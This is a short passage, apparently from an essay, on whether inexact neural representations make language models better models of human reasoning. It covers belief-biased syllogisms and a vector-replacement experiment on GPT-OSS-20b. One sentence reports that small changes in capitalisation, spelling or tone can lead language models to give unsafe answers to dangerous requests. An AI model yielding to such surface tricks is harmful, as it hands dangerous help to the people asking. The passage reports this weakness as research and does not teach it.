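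Griffiths and colleagues argue that inexactness can make a network a better model of people. People often use shortcuts in experiments where they learn and combine rules, and networks trained on many related tasks match the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do. Knowledge of the world also interferes with logical reasoning in both people and language models. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid but easy to accept because its conclusion is true.

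However, a model can resemble people and still work badly. Griffiths and colleagues also report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make language models give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. This sensitivity has no obvious benefit for the model.

The replacement experiment on GPT-OSS-20b offers a little evidence about whether departures from exact symbols are useful. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on six tasks when researchers replaced its vectors with exact fitted ones, so whatever the fit left out contributed little there. But a short program could solve those tasks, so exact symbols should be enough for them. A better test would make the same replacement on ordinary text full of idioms and ambiguous words. If the model's predictions got worse there but its logic and arithmetic did not, the departures would be useful. Researchers would first need a set of roles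 that covers ordinary text, because a poor set would also make the predictions worse.
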